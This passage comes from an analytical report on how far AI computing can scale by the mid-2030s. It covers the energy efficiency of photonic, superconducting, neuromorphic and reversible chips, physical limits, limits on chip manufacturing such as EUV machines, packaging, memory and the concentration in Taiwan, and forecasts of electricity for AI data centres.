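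Simulations of photonic chips that include the converters suggest limited room for improvement. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate maximum efficiencies of 15, 10 and 0.4 TOPS/W for three designs, with accuracy similar to 4-bit weights. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) models a design that combines many colours of light and parallel paths. With current components, its best efficiency was 3.9 TOPS/W at 2 bits, 1.4 at 4 bits and 0.025 at 8 bits, without counting memory or cooling. By comparison, Nvidia's B300 achieves 12.3 TOPS/W at 4 bits.

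Splitting a beam among many paths dims it, and amplifiers that restore the brightness use power and add noise. Halving the amplifiers' power use in the model raised efficiency only 1.1-fold at 2 bits and 1.5-fold at 6 bits. Converters are another obstacle because each extra bit of precision roughly doubles their energy use. More evidence may come from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which plans to deploy optical hardware from Lumai, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*.

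### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting chips represent bits as brief voltage pulses in metal that has no electrical resistance. Their switches, called Josephson junctions, consist of two superconductors joined by a weak link. They use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch and operate at tens to hundreds of gigahertz, according to *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (Mustafa and Köse, 2026). *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy for the most advanced transistors at 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is 300 to 500 times as much.

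Cooling cancels most of this advantage. The circuits work at about 4 kelvin, and even a perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin needs (300 − 4)/4 = 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat from them. With such a refrigerator, the advantage falls to between 4- and 7-fold. Real refrigerators need several times more energy, which could eliminate the advantage.

One superconducting 8-bit microprocessor ran at 57.2 gigahertz on 11.2 milliwatts, or 0.2 picojoules per clock cycle. Rubin uses 0.10 to 0.13 picojoules per 8-bit operation. If the 11.2 milliwatts excludes cooling, even a perfect refrigerator would raise the superconducting chip's total to about 15 picojoules per cycle. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the superconducting chip, because a microprocessor also uses energy to handle instructions, and a specialised AI chip would do more arithmetic per cycle. Snowcap Compute,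 a spin-out of the Belgian research centre IMEC, is developing superconducting chips.

The other obstacle is that superconducting memory stores little data in a given area, so designers combine superconducting circuits with conventional memory. The pulses from these circuits are only about a millivolt high and last two trillionths of a second, while ordinary chips need hundreds of millivolts or more. Drivers can raise the voltage, but the superconducting drivers with the highest output run at only a few gigahertz, far slower than the superconducting logic.

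### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons, which send a signal, or spike, only when their input is strong enough. The chips keep memory next to the circuits that use it. They also do no work for neurons that aren't spiking, so they save the most energy when few neurons are active.

Katti and colleagues list Intel's Loihi 2, from 2021, at 15 TOPS/W and SpiNNaker2, a chip described in 2019, at 6.4. Both are more efficient than the H100, which reaches 2.8 TOPS/W at 8 bits, but Rubin has since passed SpiNNaker2, even though Rubin's power figure also covers the large memory that AI models need. Loihi 2 does 34 trillion operations a second, so it would take about 500 of them to match one Rubin's 8-bit speed.

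Most neuromorphic chips use ordinary digital transistors. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that these chips therefore face the same physical limits as conventional chips and can save energy only by doing less work or moving less data. Networks of spiking neurons are also hard to train, and the software for them is immature. Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to be used first in robots and sensors, and think data centres are unlikely to install them alongside GPUs soon.

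Another proposal is to build spiking versions of language models that would need 10,000 times less computation. If it worked, the gain would come from a better algorithm rather than from more operations per joule.

### Noise, physical dynamics and reversible logic

Conventional chips use energy to make circuits behave predictably. The same inputs must always give the same output, signals must flow in one direction, and a clock must keep the parts in step. Aifer and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that makes unconventional chips, argue that hardware could save energy by dropping some of these requirements.

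A probabilistic bit flips randomly between 0 and 1 with a probability the designer can adjust. When linked, such bits can produce random samples for an AI model without first calculating random numbers. Other circuits solve equations by letting noisy voltages settle. A multiplication that takes tens to hundreds of transistors on a conventional chip may take only a handful of components in these devices. FLOP/J describes them poorly because one physical process can replace many operations. A fairer test is to compare the time and energy they need for a complete task with those of a current GPU. Both matter because slower circuits often use less energy.

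Reversible logic is designed to avoid the heat that comes from erasing bits. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so the Landauer limit on erasing bits does not apply to it. To benefit, the circuit must also recover the electrical energy stored on its wires, which requires charging them slowly. A wire with resistance R and capacitance C, charged to voltage V over a long time t, loses about CV² × RC/t. Charging it ten times more slowly cuts the loss to a tenth.

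However, the circuit also calculates ten times more slowly. With a fixed electricity supply, a data centre could then do ten times as much computing, but it would need a hundred times as many chips. On the same scaling, a thousandfold gain would take a million times as many chips. Reversible circuits also need extra memory to hold intermediate results until they can run the calculation backwards to clear them. Chips would have to become much cheaper, or switches much faster, before reversible circuits could greatly expand the world's computing power.

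### How the results compare

| Hardware | TOPS/W | Precision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 7.6–9.7 | 8-bit | Rating for a full chip |
| Nvidia Rubin | 15–19 | 4-bit | Rating for a full chip |
| Analogue memory (Nadalini and colleagues) | 18.9–57.5 | 8-bit inputs, 4-bit weights | Measured, 2 million weights |
| Analogue flash (Narayanan and colleagues) | 4.2 | 8-bit inputs, about 3-bit weights | Measured, 24 million weights |
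| Light-based (Lightmatter) | 0.8 | 16-bit | Company's figure for a working processor |
| Light-based (Morison and colleagues) | 1.4 | 4-bit | Simulation without memory or cooling |

Analogue memory has the best result here, but it would have to grow from millions of weights to hundreds of billions while keeping its efficiency. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unconventional hardware, found that no technology was best in every respect and that each suited different uses. The US Department of Energy aims to make microelectronics 100 times as energy-efficient within a decade and 1,000 times within two. This is a research goal, so a forecast for the mid-2030s should still rely on the roughly tenfold gain over Rubin expected from conventional chips.

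### Forethought's estimate of the physical limit

In the longer run, new hardware could matter far more. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate how efficient chips could become if they approached the Landauer limit. Forethought, the research organisation that published the work, calls it a rough research note. The calculation has four steps:

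1. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule.
2. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, and the authors round the total to 10.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.
4. Current chips do about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

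The starting point of 10¹³ FLOP/J was high for early 2025, when Nvidia's B200 did 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 8 bits, but Rubin nearly reaches it. Starting from the average chip installed at the end of 2026 would raise the result to 6.9 orders of magnitude, but the other two inputs affect the result much more.

Ten erasures is too few for an ordinary circuit. A standard 8-bit multiplier contains 64 AND gates, each of which turns two bits into one, and 48 full adders, each of which turns three bits into two. If each of these erases about one bit, a multiplication erases about 112. To erase only 10, a circuit would have to perform nearly all its intermediate steps reversibly, but Davidson and colleagues present 10 as a limit for non-reversible computing.

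With reversible steps, however, a circuit could erase far fewer than 10 bits per multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications but involves only 2n² input numbers. A fully reversible circuit could keep everything until the end and then erase at most those inputs, or 16n² bits at 8-bit precision. If n is 1,000, that is 0.016 bits per multiplication.

Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum energy for predictable digital logic at about 100 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, per switch, around 140 times the Landauer limit. They say a digital multiplication and addition together take thousands of switches. The last row of the table below assumes 2,000 switches for the pair, or 1,000 per operation.

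| Energy per event | Events per operation | FLOP/J | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| Landauer limit | 112 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.4 |
| 100 kT | 10 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.4 |
| 100 kT | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 |

The figure in the last row is only about twice the central estimate of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for conventional chips at 8 bits, even though it leaves out the energy used by wires. Two changes to the assumptions therefore remove about four of the 6.5 orders of magnitude.

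This doesn't make Forethought's figure physically impossible. A circuit could recover most of the energy in each switch, and neural networks can tolerate some errors, so they might work with less than 100 kT per switch. But a 3-million-fold improvement would require a technology that achieves both cheaply and quickly. For current technology, Davidson and colleagues themselves use the roughly 200-fold limit described earlier.

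### Comparisons with the human brain

Rubin's efficiency, at either 8 or 4 bits, falls within one estimated range for the brain, which people often cite as proof that computers could be far more efficient. The brain runs on about 20 watts. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that it has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each neuron fires on average 0.7 times a second. If each signal reaching a synapse counts as one operation, the brain performs 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

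Comparing energy use by task gives a similar result. At a speaking rate of about 200 words a minute, the brain uses about 6 joules per word. In public tests of 12 language models on Nvidia chips, the models generally used less energy per word.

Neither comparison is much of a guide to what engineers can build. A synapse releases chemicals partly at random, and the timing of signals matters, so one synaptic event may be worth much less or much more than a multiplication. The result also depends on which energy use is included. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the brain's grey matter spends only about 0.05 watts on computation and far more on communication. Dividing by 0.05 watts instead of 20 makes the brain look 400 times as efficient, at up to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

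The brain and a GPU also work under different conditions. A GPU saves energy by using each weight it fetches for many users at once, whereas the brain serves one person, without delay. The brain's synapses may hold 59 to 590 terabytes of information, while the largest of 170 AI chips and systems that Olin-Ammentorp compared held 0.288 terabytes.

The brain does not set an upper limit on efficiency either, because evolution was limited to living cells and did not select for multiplying matrices. The brain's main advantage may be that it needs fewer operations to learn. A human body using 100 watts consumes about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, roughly the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion weights. If people learn more than such a model from the same energy, better algorithms might close the gap without improving FLOP/J.

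## How many more AI chips factories could make

By 2030, factories could probably make about 20 times as much AI computing capacity a year as they sold in 2026, and by 2035 about 170 times as much. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three. So far, chipmakers have increased output partly by switching production lines from phone and PC chips to AI chips, but few of the newest lines are left to switch. Further growth depends on new factories, which take two to three years to build, and on lithography machines that only one company makes.

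### From wafer to server

Accelerators are made on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on each wafer in thousands of steps. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a stencil to draw a pattern on the wafer. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel counts about 70 such layers on a 3-nanometre wafer. About 20 of them need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

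The fab's customers then have the wafer cut into dies. Memory makers stack layers of DRAM, the working memory of phones and PCs, into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC's CoWoS process joins the logic dies and the HBM on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build the finished packages into servers.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Capacity | Recent growth | Time to add capacity |
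|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung, Intel | 3.8 million wafers in 2025 | 1.5-fold in 2025 | 2–3 years |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | 1.9-fold in 2025 | about 2 years |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 | 1.9-fold in 2026 | 7–9 months for equipment |
| EUV machines | ASML | about 70 machines in 2026 | about 15% a year | 2 years or more |

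The wafer and HBM figures come from Epoch AI, and the EUV figures from Patel. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives the packaging capacity, which is well above the 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month that Epoch AI had assumed for the end of 2026. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) gives the lead time for packaging equipment. Server assembly doesn't need a fab's ultra-clean rooms, so companies should be able to expand it faster than they can build fabs.

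### How much of the supply AI already uses

Epoch AI has estimated how much of each component the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. It starts from the number of chips each company sold, adds unsold and unfinished chips for Nvidia and AMD, and works out the wafers and memory they needed. For logic, the formula is:

wafers = dies needed / (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

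Making a million GPUs would take about 53,000 wafers if each GPU has two dies of the largest size an EUV machine can print, 26 by 33 millimetres. A wafer holds about 57 such dies. If 70% of the dies and 95% of the packages work, each wafer yields about 19 GPUs.

Epoch AI estimates the total supply of logic by dividing TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by their estimated price. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has about 90% of the market, the world total was about 445,000. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that Patel founded, put TSMC's output that quarter at 385,000. Epoch AI estimates the supply of packaging from analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity, and the supply of HBM from the memory makers' revenue and market shares.

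Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. A more detailed version of the estimate gives 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

Changes in AI's share of capacity over time are better evidence of a shortage than a high share alone. CoWoS packaging is used almost entirely for AI chips, so if Epoch AI counted only the lines in use, AI's share would be high even if half the lines were idle. The four designers used 98 to 99% of CoWoS capacity around the end of 2024, but only 83 to 86% from the second quarter of 2025, after TSMC had expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, probably partly because newer chips carry more of it (288 gigabytes in Nvidia's B300, compared with 80 in the H100) and US export controls had cut off Chinese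 buyers. Packaging was therefore probably the tightest constraint at the start of 2025, and memory by the end of the year.

### A gain that can happen only once

If AI used 12% of advanced logic in 2025, giving it the rest would have raised AI chip output about 8-fold (1/0.12), provided that memory and packaging kept up. With the revised share of 10%, output would have risen 10-fold. Once every advanced line makes AI chips, only new factories, better yields or better chip designs can increase output further.

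Much of this gain has already happened. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Nvidia, Google and Amazon have been moving their newest chips to that generation. Taking over the remaining 3-nanometre lines would raise AI chip output 1.7-fold from a 60% share, but only 1.2-fold from an 86% share.

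AI's share of all advanced logic is lower. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 33% of its wafer revenue from 3-nanometre chips, 28% from 5-nanometre and 8% from 2-nanometre, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. If AI accounts for 60% of the 3-nanometre revenue, that is 29% of the revenue from all three. Including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which belong to the 5-nanometre family, would raise the share, so the remaining gain is at most about 3.5-fold. The comparison with 2025 is rough because SemiAnalysis counts all "AI-related" wafers and Epoch AI counts only accelerators.

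Phones are the obvious source of extra wafers, since high memory prices are already reducing phone sales. SemiAnalysis calculates that about 700,000 Rubin GPUs could be made from a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for smartphones. That is 6 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the AI capacity sold in 2026. Using all of those wafers would add only about 80% to that year's capacity.

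### How many EUV machines a gigawatt of chips needs

Patel measures output by the electricity that the finished servers draw. A gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes.
2. The 5-nanometre and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
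3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.
4. Two million passes a year therefore take about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Patel's figure for logic wafers looks high. Nvidia's data-centre design, described earlier, works out to about 400,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt, which would need only about 21,000 wafers at 19 GPUs per wafer. Other processors and network chips in the servers must account for some of the difference. Even if the true number of 3-nanometre wafers were half of Patel's figure, a gigawatt would still need about 2.5 EUV machines, because much of the EUV work is for memory.

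Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. ASML could make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700 by the end of the decade. If chipmakers used all of them for AI, they could make 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

ASML's plans have grown since then. JPMorgan analysts report that the company is looking for ways to make more than 110 EUV machines in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. In October 2026, ASML said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030. Such plans can fall behind schedule, though. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that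 ASML aimed to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, but the company still hasn't reached that number.

The difficulty of building more EUV lithography machines is a bigger obstacle than their price. The 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs around $50 billion. Each machine contains a light source that hits falling droplets of tin with a laser, mirrors that few people in the world can make, and two stages that accelerate at nine times the rate of gravity while staying aligned to within nanometres. Over ten thousand companies supply parts. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and spends months putting it back together.

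### Output in 2030 and 2035

TSMC plans to build 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, for both advanced chips and packaging, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on its October 2026 results. Its second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects to double its 2-nanometre output in 2027.

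The company will invest $60 to 64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect it to invest $75 to 90 billion in 2027. If it spends as much in 2028 as in 2027, its three-year total will be more than twice the roughly $100 billion it spent from 2023 to 2025. World output of advanced wafers rose from an annual rate of 1.9 million in early 2024 to 4.3 million at the end of 2025, a gain of about 2.5 million. Newer fabs cost more per wafer, so twice the money might add 2.5 to 5 million wafers a year, which would bring output to between 7 and 9 million a year by about 2030.

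Suppose the total is 8 million wafers and AI gets 70% of them, or 5.6 million. At Patel's figure of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, those would make 92 gigawatts of Rubin chips. One Rubin counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents, so one gigawatt of Rubin chips is about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and 92 gigawatts is about 320 million.

Chips will also get faster by 2030. Rubin has about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, a fifth of the final single-layer density on the industry's roadmap. If the industry reaches that density by 2035 and speed rises in proportion, a wafer will provide about twice as much computing as a wafer of Rubin chips in 2030, and five times as much in 2035. Output in 2030 would be 640 million H100-equivalents, roughly 20 times the 30 million sold in 2026.

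The other components could plausibly keep up. Ninety-two gigawatts of chips would take 1.3 million DRAM wafers a month. Patel thinks memory makers may reach a million, so AI would need either more wafers than that or a design with less memory. Packaging looks easier. If a CoWoS wafer holds about ten packages of Rubin's size, 37 million GPUs a year would need about 310,000 wafers a month, and TSMC already plans 260,000 by 2028. There should also be enough EUV machines, since 92 gigawatts would take about 320 of the roughly 750 that chipmakers should have by the end of 2030.

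Nobody has announced fabs as far ahead as 2035, so the best available guide to chip output that year is the number of EUV machines. If ASML makes 130 to 200 a year in the early 2030s, chipmakers will have about 1,500 by 2035. If two-thirds of them were used for AI chips, they could produce the equivalent of 290 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year. With the fivefold gain per wafer, that would be 5 billion H100-equivalents a year.

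| | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines installed | 350 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Computing per wafer, relative to Rubin | – | 2 | 5 |
| H100-equivalents made in the year | 30 million | 640 million | 5 billion |
| Growth since 2026 | – | 20-fold | 170-fold |

Twenty-fold growth in four years is 2.1-fold a year, a little slower than the recent Epoch AI figure of 2.5-fold. If a wafer yields twice as many GPUs as Patel assumes, output could stay on the recent trend until 2030. After 2030, growth falls to about 1.5-fold a year. If growth is steady between these dates and chips last five years, the installed stock at the end of 2035 would be about 250 times that of 2026.

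### What a hundredfold increase would take

A hundredfold increase in yearly output means 3 billion H100-equivalents a year. With Rubin chips, that is about 860 gigawatts.

| Needed each year | With Rubin chips | With five times the computing per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre (or newer) wafers | 47 million | 9.4 million |
| 5-nanometre wafers | 5 million | 1 million |
| DRAM wafers | 146 million | 29 million |
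| EUV machines in use | 3,000 | 600 |

With today's chips, AI alone would need nearly nine times as many EUV machines as exist now. ASML would have to deliver about 300 a year from 2027 to reach that number by the end of 2035. With chips five times as productive, 600 machines would be enough, and that many could be making AI chips in the early 2030s.

The figures in the right-hand column depend on two assumptions that may be wrong. Newer logic wafers need more EUV passes than older ones, although faster machines may compensate. Memory would also have to improve as much as logic, but DRAM density has been rising slowly. If memory didn't improve at all, a hundredfold increase would need 146 million DRAM wafers a year, or 12 million a month. Stacking memory cells in three dimensions could help by storing far more bits for each EUV pass, but Patel doesn't expect it before the end of the decade.

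Ordinary DRAM would be a poor substitute for HBM in fast accelerators. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds three to four times as many bits, but a stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of chip edge delivers about 0.1.

### Which stage will run short next

Patel argues that the main constraint has moved from electricity and data centres back to chips. Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, while a fab takes two to three years. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building, so they will have few new fabs before late 2027 or 2028. Patel expects a shortage of clean rooms to limit output in 2026 and 2027, and a shortage of EUV machines to limit it from 2028 or 2029. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* also argues that shortages of advanced logic and memory are holding back the largest data-centre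 companies.

Others still see packaging as the tightest stage. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* called CoWoS "the binding constraint" in 2026, and AsiaAI.FYI expects it to remain a significant bottleneck until at least 2028. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both advanced wafers and CoWoS. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a computing policy researcher, describes a broader set of shortages that includes memory, clean rooms and gas turbines.

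These views conflict less than they seem to, because several stages of production can be at capacity at once. Stages with shorter lead times can catch up with demand sooner. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026 and can get new equipment within a year, so packaging may limit sales in a given quarter but is unlikely to limit them for a decade. Fabs and EUV machines are the more serious long-term constraints.

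TSMC's outlook also supports the view that chips are scarcer than electricity. Before it expands, the company checks its customers' finances, construction sites and power supply, and it sent teams to the United States for this. It still expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on the October results. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, but it also has good reason to avoid building too much. Creative Strategies estimates that a fab loses money when it runs below 75 to 80% of capacity. That risk helps explain why suppliers build less than AI companies ask for.

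Older fabs could relieve a shortage of EUV machines, because chipmakers can produce 7-nanometre chips without them. Patel thinks chipmakers could turn to these fabs if compute becomes valuable enough, but warns that the chips would perform much worse than expected from their FLOP/s. Large models run across many chips, and older chips have to send more data between packages, which is slow. Blackwell and Hopper use similar manufacturing processes, yet Blackwell produces about 20 times as much output with some large models at the same response speed. A new 7-nanometre design could copy some of those improvements but not all.

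### The concentration in Taiwan

TSMC makes about 90% of advanced logic chips, mostly in Taiwan, where it also plans to build about 70% of its new plants. A war, blockade or large earthquake there could stop most production of AI chips at once. Patel estimates that without Taiwan, Intel and Samsung could supply only 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year at the end of the decade, instead of hundreds. Patel expected the United States alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026.

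If Taiwan's chip fabs were lost, AI chips already in data centres would keep working, but the total stock would nearly stop growing. Evacuating TSMC's engineers would preserve much of their knowledge, but they would still need years to build new fabs. Lithography machines also contain chips from Taiwan, which would slow the rebuilding further.

Chip production outside Taiwan is growing from a low base. TSMC is considering building in Texas as well as Arizona, and is discussing a partnership with Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* presents Samsung as a single supplier of logic, memory and packaging, and Intel as a source of packaging in the United States. But Samsung still produces too many faulty advanced chips, and Intel earns little from making chips for other companies. An Arizona factory also only partly reduces the risk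 of relying on Taiwan if its wafers have to go there for packaging.

### Could AI and robots build factories faster?

All the estimates above assume that people build fabs at about the present speed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI and robots did all the work, from mining raw materials to running the fabs. Robots would build factories that made chips and more robots, which would then build more factories. Twice as many robots could do twice as much building, so even a small improvement in robot design would make growth accelerate. Forethought sees about an 80% chance that this feedback loop would speed up over time, and estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold before it ran out of energy on Earth.

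The 80% applies only after full automation, and it leaves out regulation, war and other human obstacles. Forethought expects chip production to be the last part of AI development to be automated, because it involves many kinds of physical work and robotics has progressed slowly. Fabs also take years to build. If each generation of factories took two years and doubled capacity, a hundredfold increase would take about 13 years. Robots would have to shorten each generation to one year for the increase to take less than seven.

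A new factory also needs manufacturing expertise and lithography machines. Elon Musk wants Terafab to make a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two, but doubts that a newcomer could quickly learn to make advanced chips in it, since TSMC's methods rest on decades of experience. Building factories faster would also achieve little if ASML's suppliers still made the machines' mirrors by hand at the old pace.

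AI could help sooner inside existing fabs by finding defects or keeping machines running for more of the day, but these gains are limited. Raising the share of working dies from 70% to 100% would increase output 1.4-fold, and running EUV machines 100% of the time instead of 90% would increase their output 1.1-fold.

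## How much electricity AI could be supplied with by the mid-2030s

By the end of 2035, the world's AI data centres could probably have about 500 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity, ten times as much as at the end of 2026. The plausible range is 275 to 850 GW. Capacity here means the most power the sites can draw at once, and their average consumption is much lower. The world could generate that much electricity, but delivering it on time is harder because power lines, turbines and large transformers often take longer to obtain than a data centre takes to build.

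### From chip power to grid demand

A chip's rated power is only the start of the calculation. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, provide most of the other inputs. They work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US government funds. Suppose a company installs chips with a combined rating of 1 GW:

1. Other processors, memory and network equipment raise the total to about 1.75 GW. This follows from Epoch AI's multiplier of two for the whole site, once cooling is taken out.
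2. Cooling and losses in the power supply add about 14% in AI data centres, which brings the maximum draw to 2 GW.
3. The servers are not always busy, so average consumption is lower. At an average of 46% of the maximum, the site draws 0.9 GW.
4. A gigawatt drawn for a whole year is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), so the site uses about 8 TWh a year.

The 46% comes from a formula that Smith and colleagues use for servers:

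average power = busy power × u + idle power × (1 − u)

Here u is utilisation, the average share of a server's computing capacity in use over the year. For 2030 they assume 80% for training and 20% for running models. With training taking about a fifth of AI servers' power, overall utilisation is 32%. An idle server draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy one draws all of it, average power draw is 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.68, or 46% of rated power.

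The low figure for running models reflects the need to keep enough servers ready for the busiest hours. It comes from conversations with industry experts, and hardly any measurements exist to check it. It looks low for a period in which AI companies can't get all the chips they want. When Smith and colleagues set both idle power and utilisation for running models to 30%, their estimate of US data centres' electricity use rose by about 20%, but the capacity needed stayed the same because the equipment hadn't changed.

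Data centre operators also request larger grid connections than they use. Smith and colleagues estimate that average consumption is only about half of what the connection allows, because operators keep spare equipment and leave room for maintenance. A forecast in gigawatts can refer to average consumption, maximum draw or requested connections, so the largest figure may be twice the smallest.

### AI data centres and all data centres

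Many forecasts of "AI's electricity use" cover all data centres, including those that store files, host websites and run company software. Smith and colleagues project that in 2030 AI servers will use 55% of the electricity consumed by US data centres, or about 63% if their cooling is included. Using the connection capacity of all data centres as an estimate of AI's average consumption would overstate it about threefold.

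*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports a forecast by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises on energy policy. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA expects the world's data centres to consume about 1,000 TWh in 2030, double the present level. In April, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gave 485 TWh for 2025 and 950 TWh for 2030, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling.

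In the April figures, total data-centre consumption rises by 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Unless other data centres use less than they do now, consumption at AI-focused sites can rise by at most that much. If it triples, the increase is twice what those sites used in 2025, so they used at most about 230 TWh that year and would use at most 700 TWh in 2030, an average of 80 GW.

### What the forecasts for 2030 measure

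Epoch AI made its power forecasts with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. To estimate how fast the power needed for a single training run will grow, they divided the growth in compute by the growth in chip efficiency, and then by the growth in the length of runs. For example, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and duration 1.15-fold, power must grow 2.8-fold. They forecast growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Starting from runs that drew just over 100 megawatts, a single run would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Developers might spread such a run over several sites, as Google DeepMind has done with smaller ones.

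The other forecasts include one from the consultancy Bain (2025) and one from the property company JLL, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026).

| Forecaster | Scope | Method | Result for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and EPRI | One training run | Trends in compute, efficiency and duration | 4–16 GW |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | AI data centres | Trends in chip production and investment, other forecasts | Over 50 GW in the US, over 100 GW worldwide |
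| Smith and colleagues | All US data centres | Equipment installed × average power | 649 TWh (74 GW on average, 148 GW of connections) |
| IEA, November 2026 | All data centres worldwide | Energy model, with satellite tracking of sites | About 1,000 TWh (114 GW on average) |
| Bain | Computing demand | Growth in demand for AI compute | 100 GW in the US, 200 GW worldwide |
| JLL | All data centres worldwide | Property-market forecast | 200 GW of capacity |

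The capacity of all AI data centres is growing faster than Epoch AI and EPRI forecast. Their forecast started from an estimated 5 GW in the United States and assumed that the country would keep half of the world's capacity. If its share is still half, the United States already has 25 GW of the 50 GW in place worldwide at the end of 2026. If the world kept adding 25 GW a year, as it did in 2026, it would reach 100 GW by the end of 2028.

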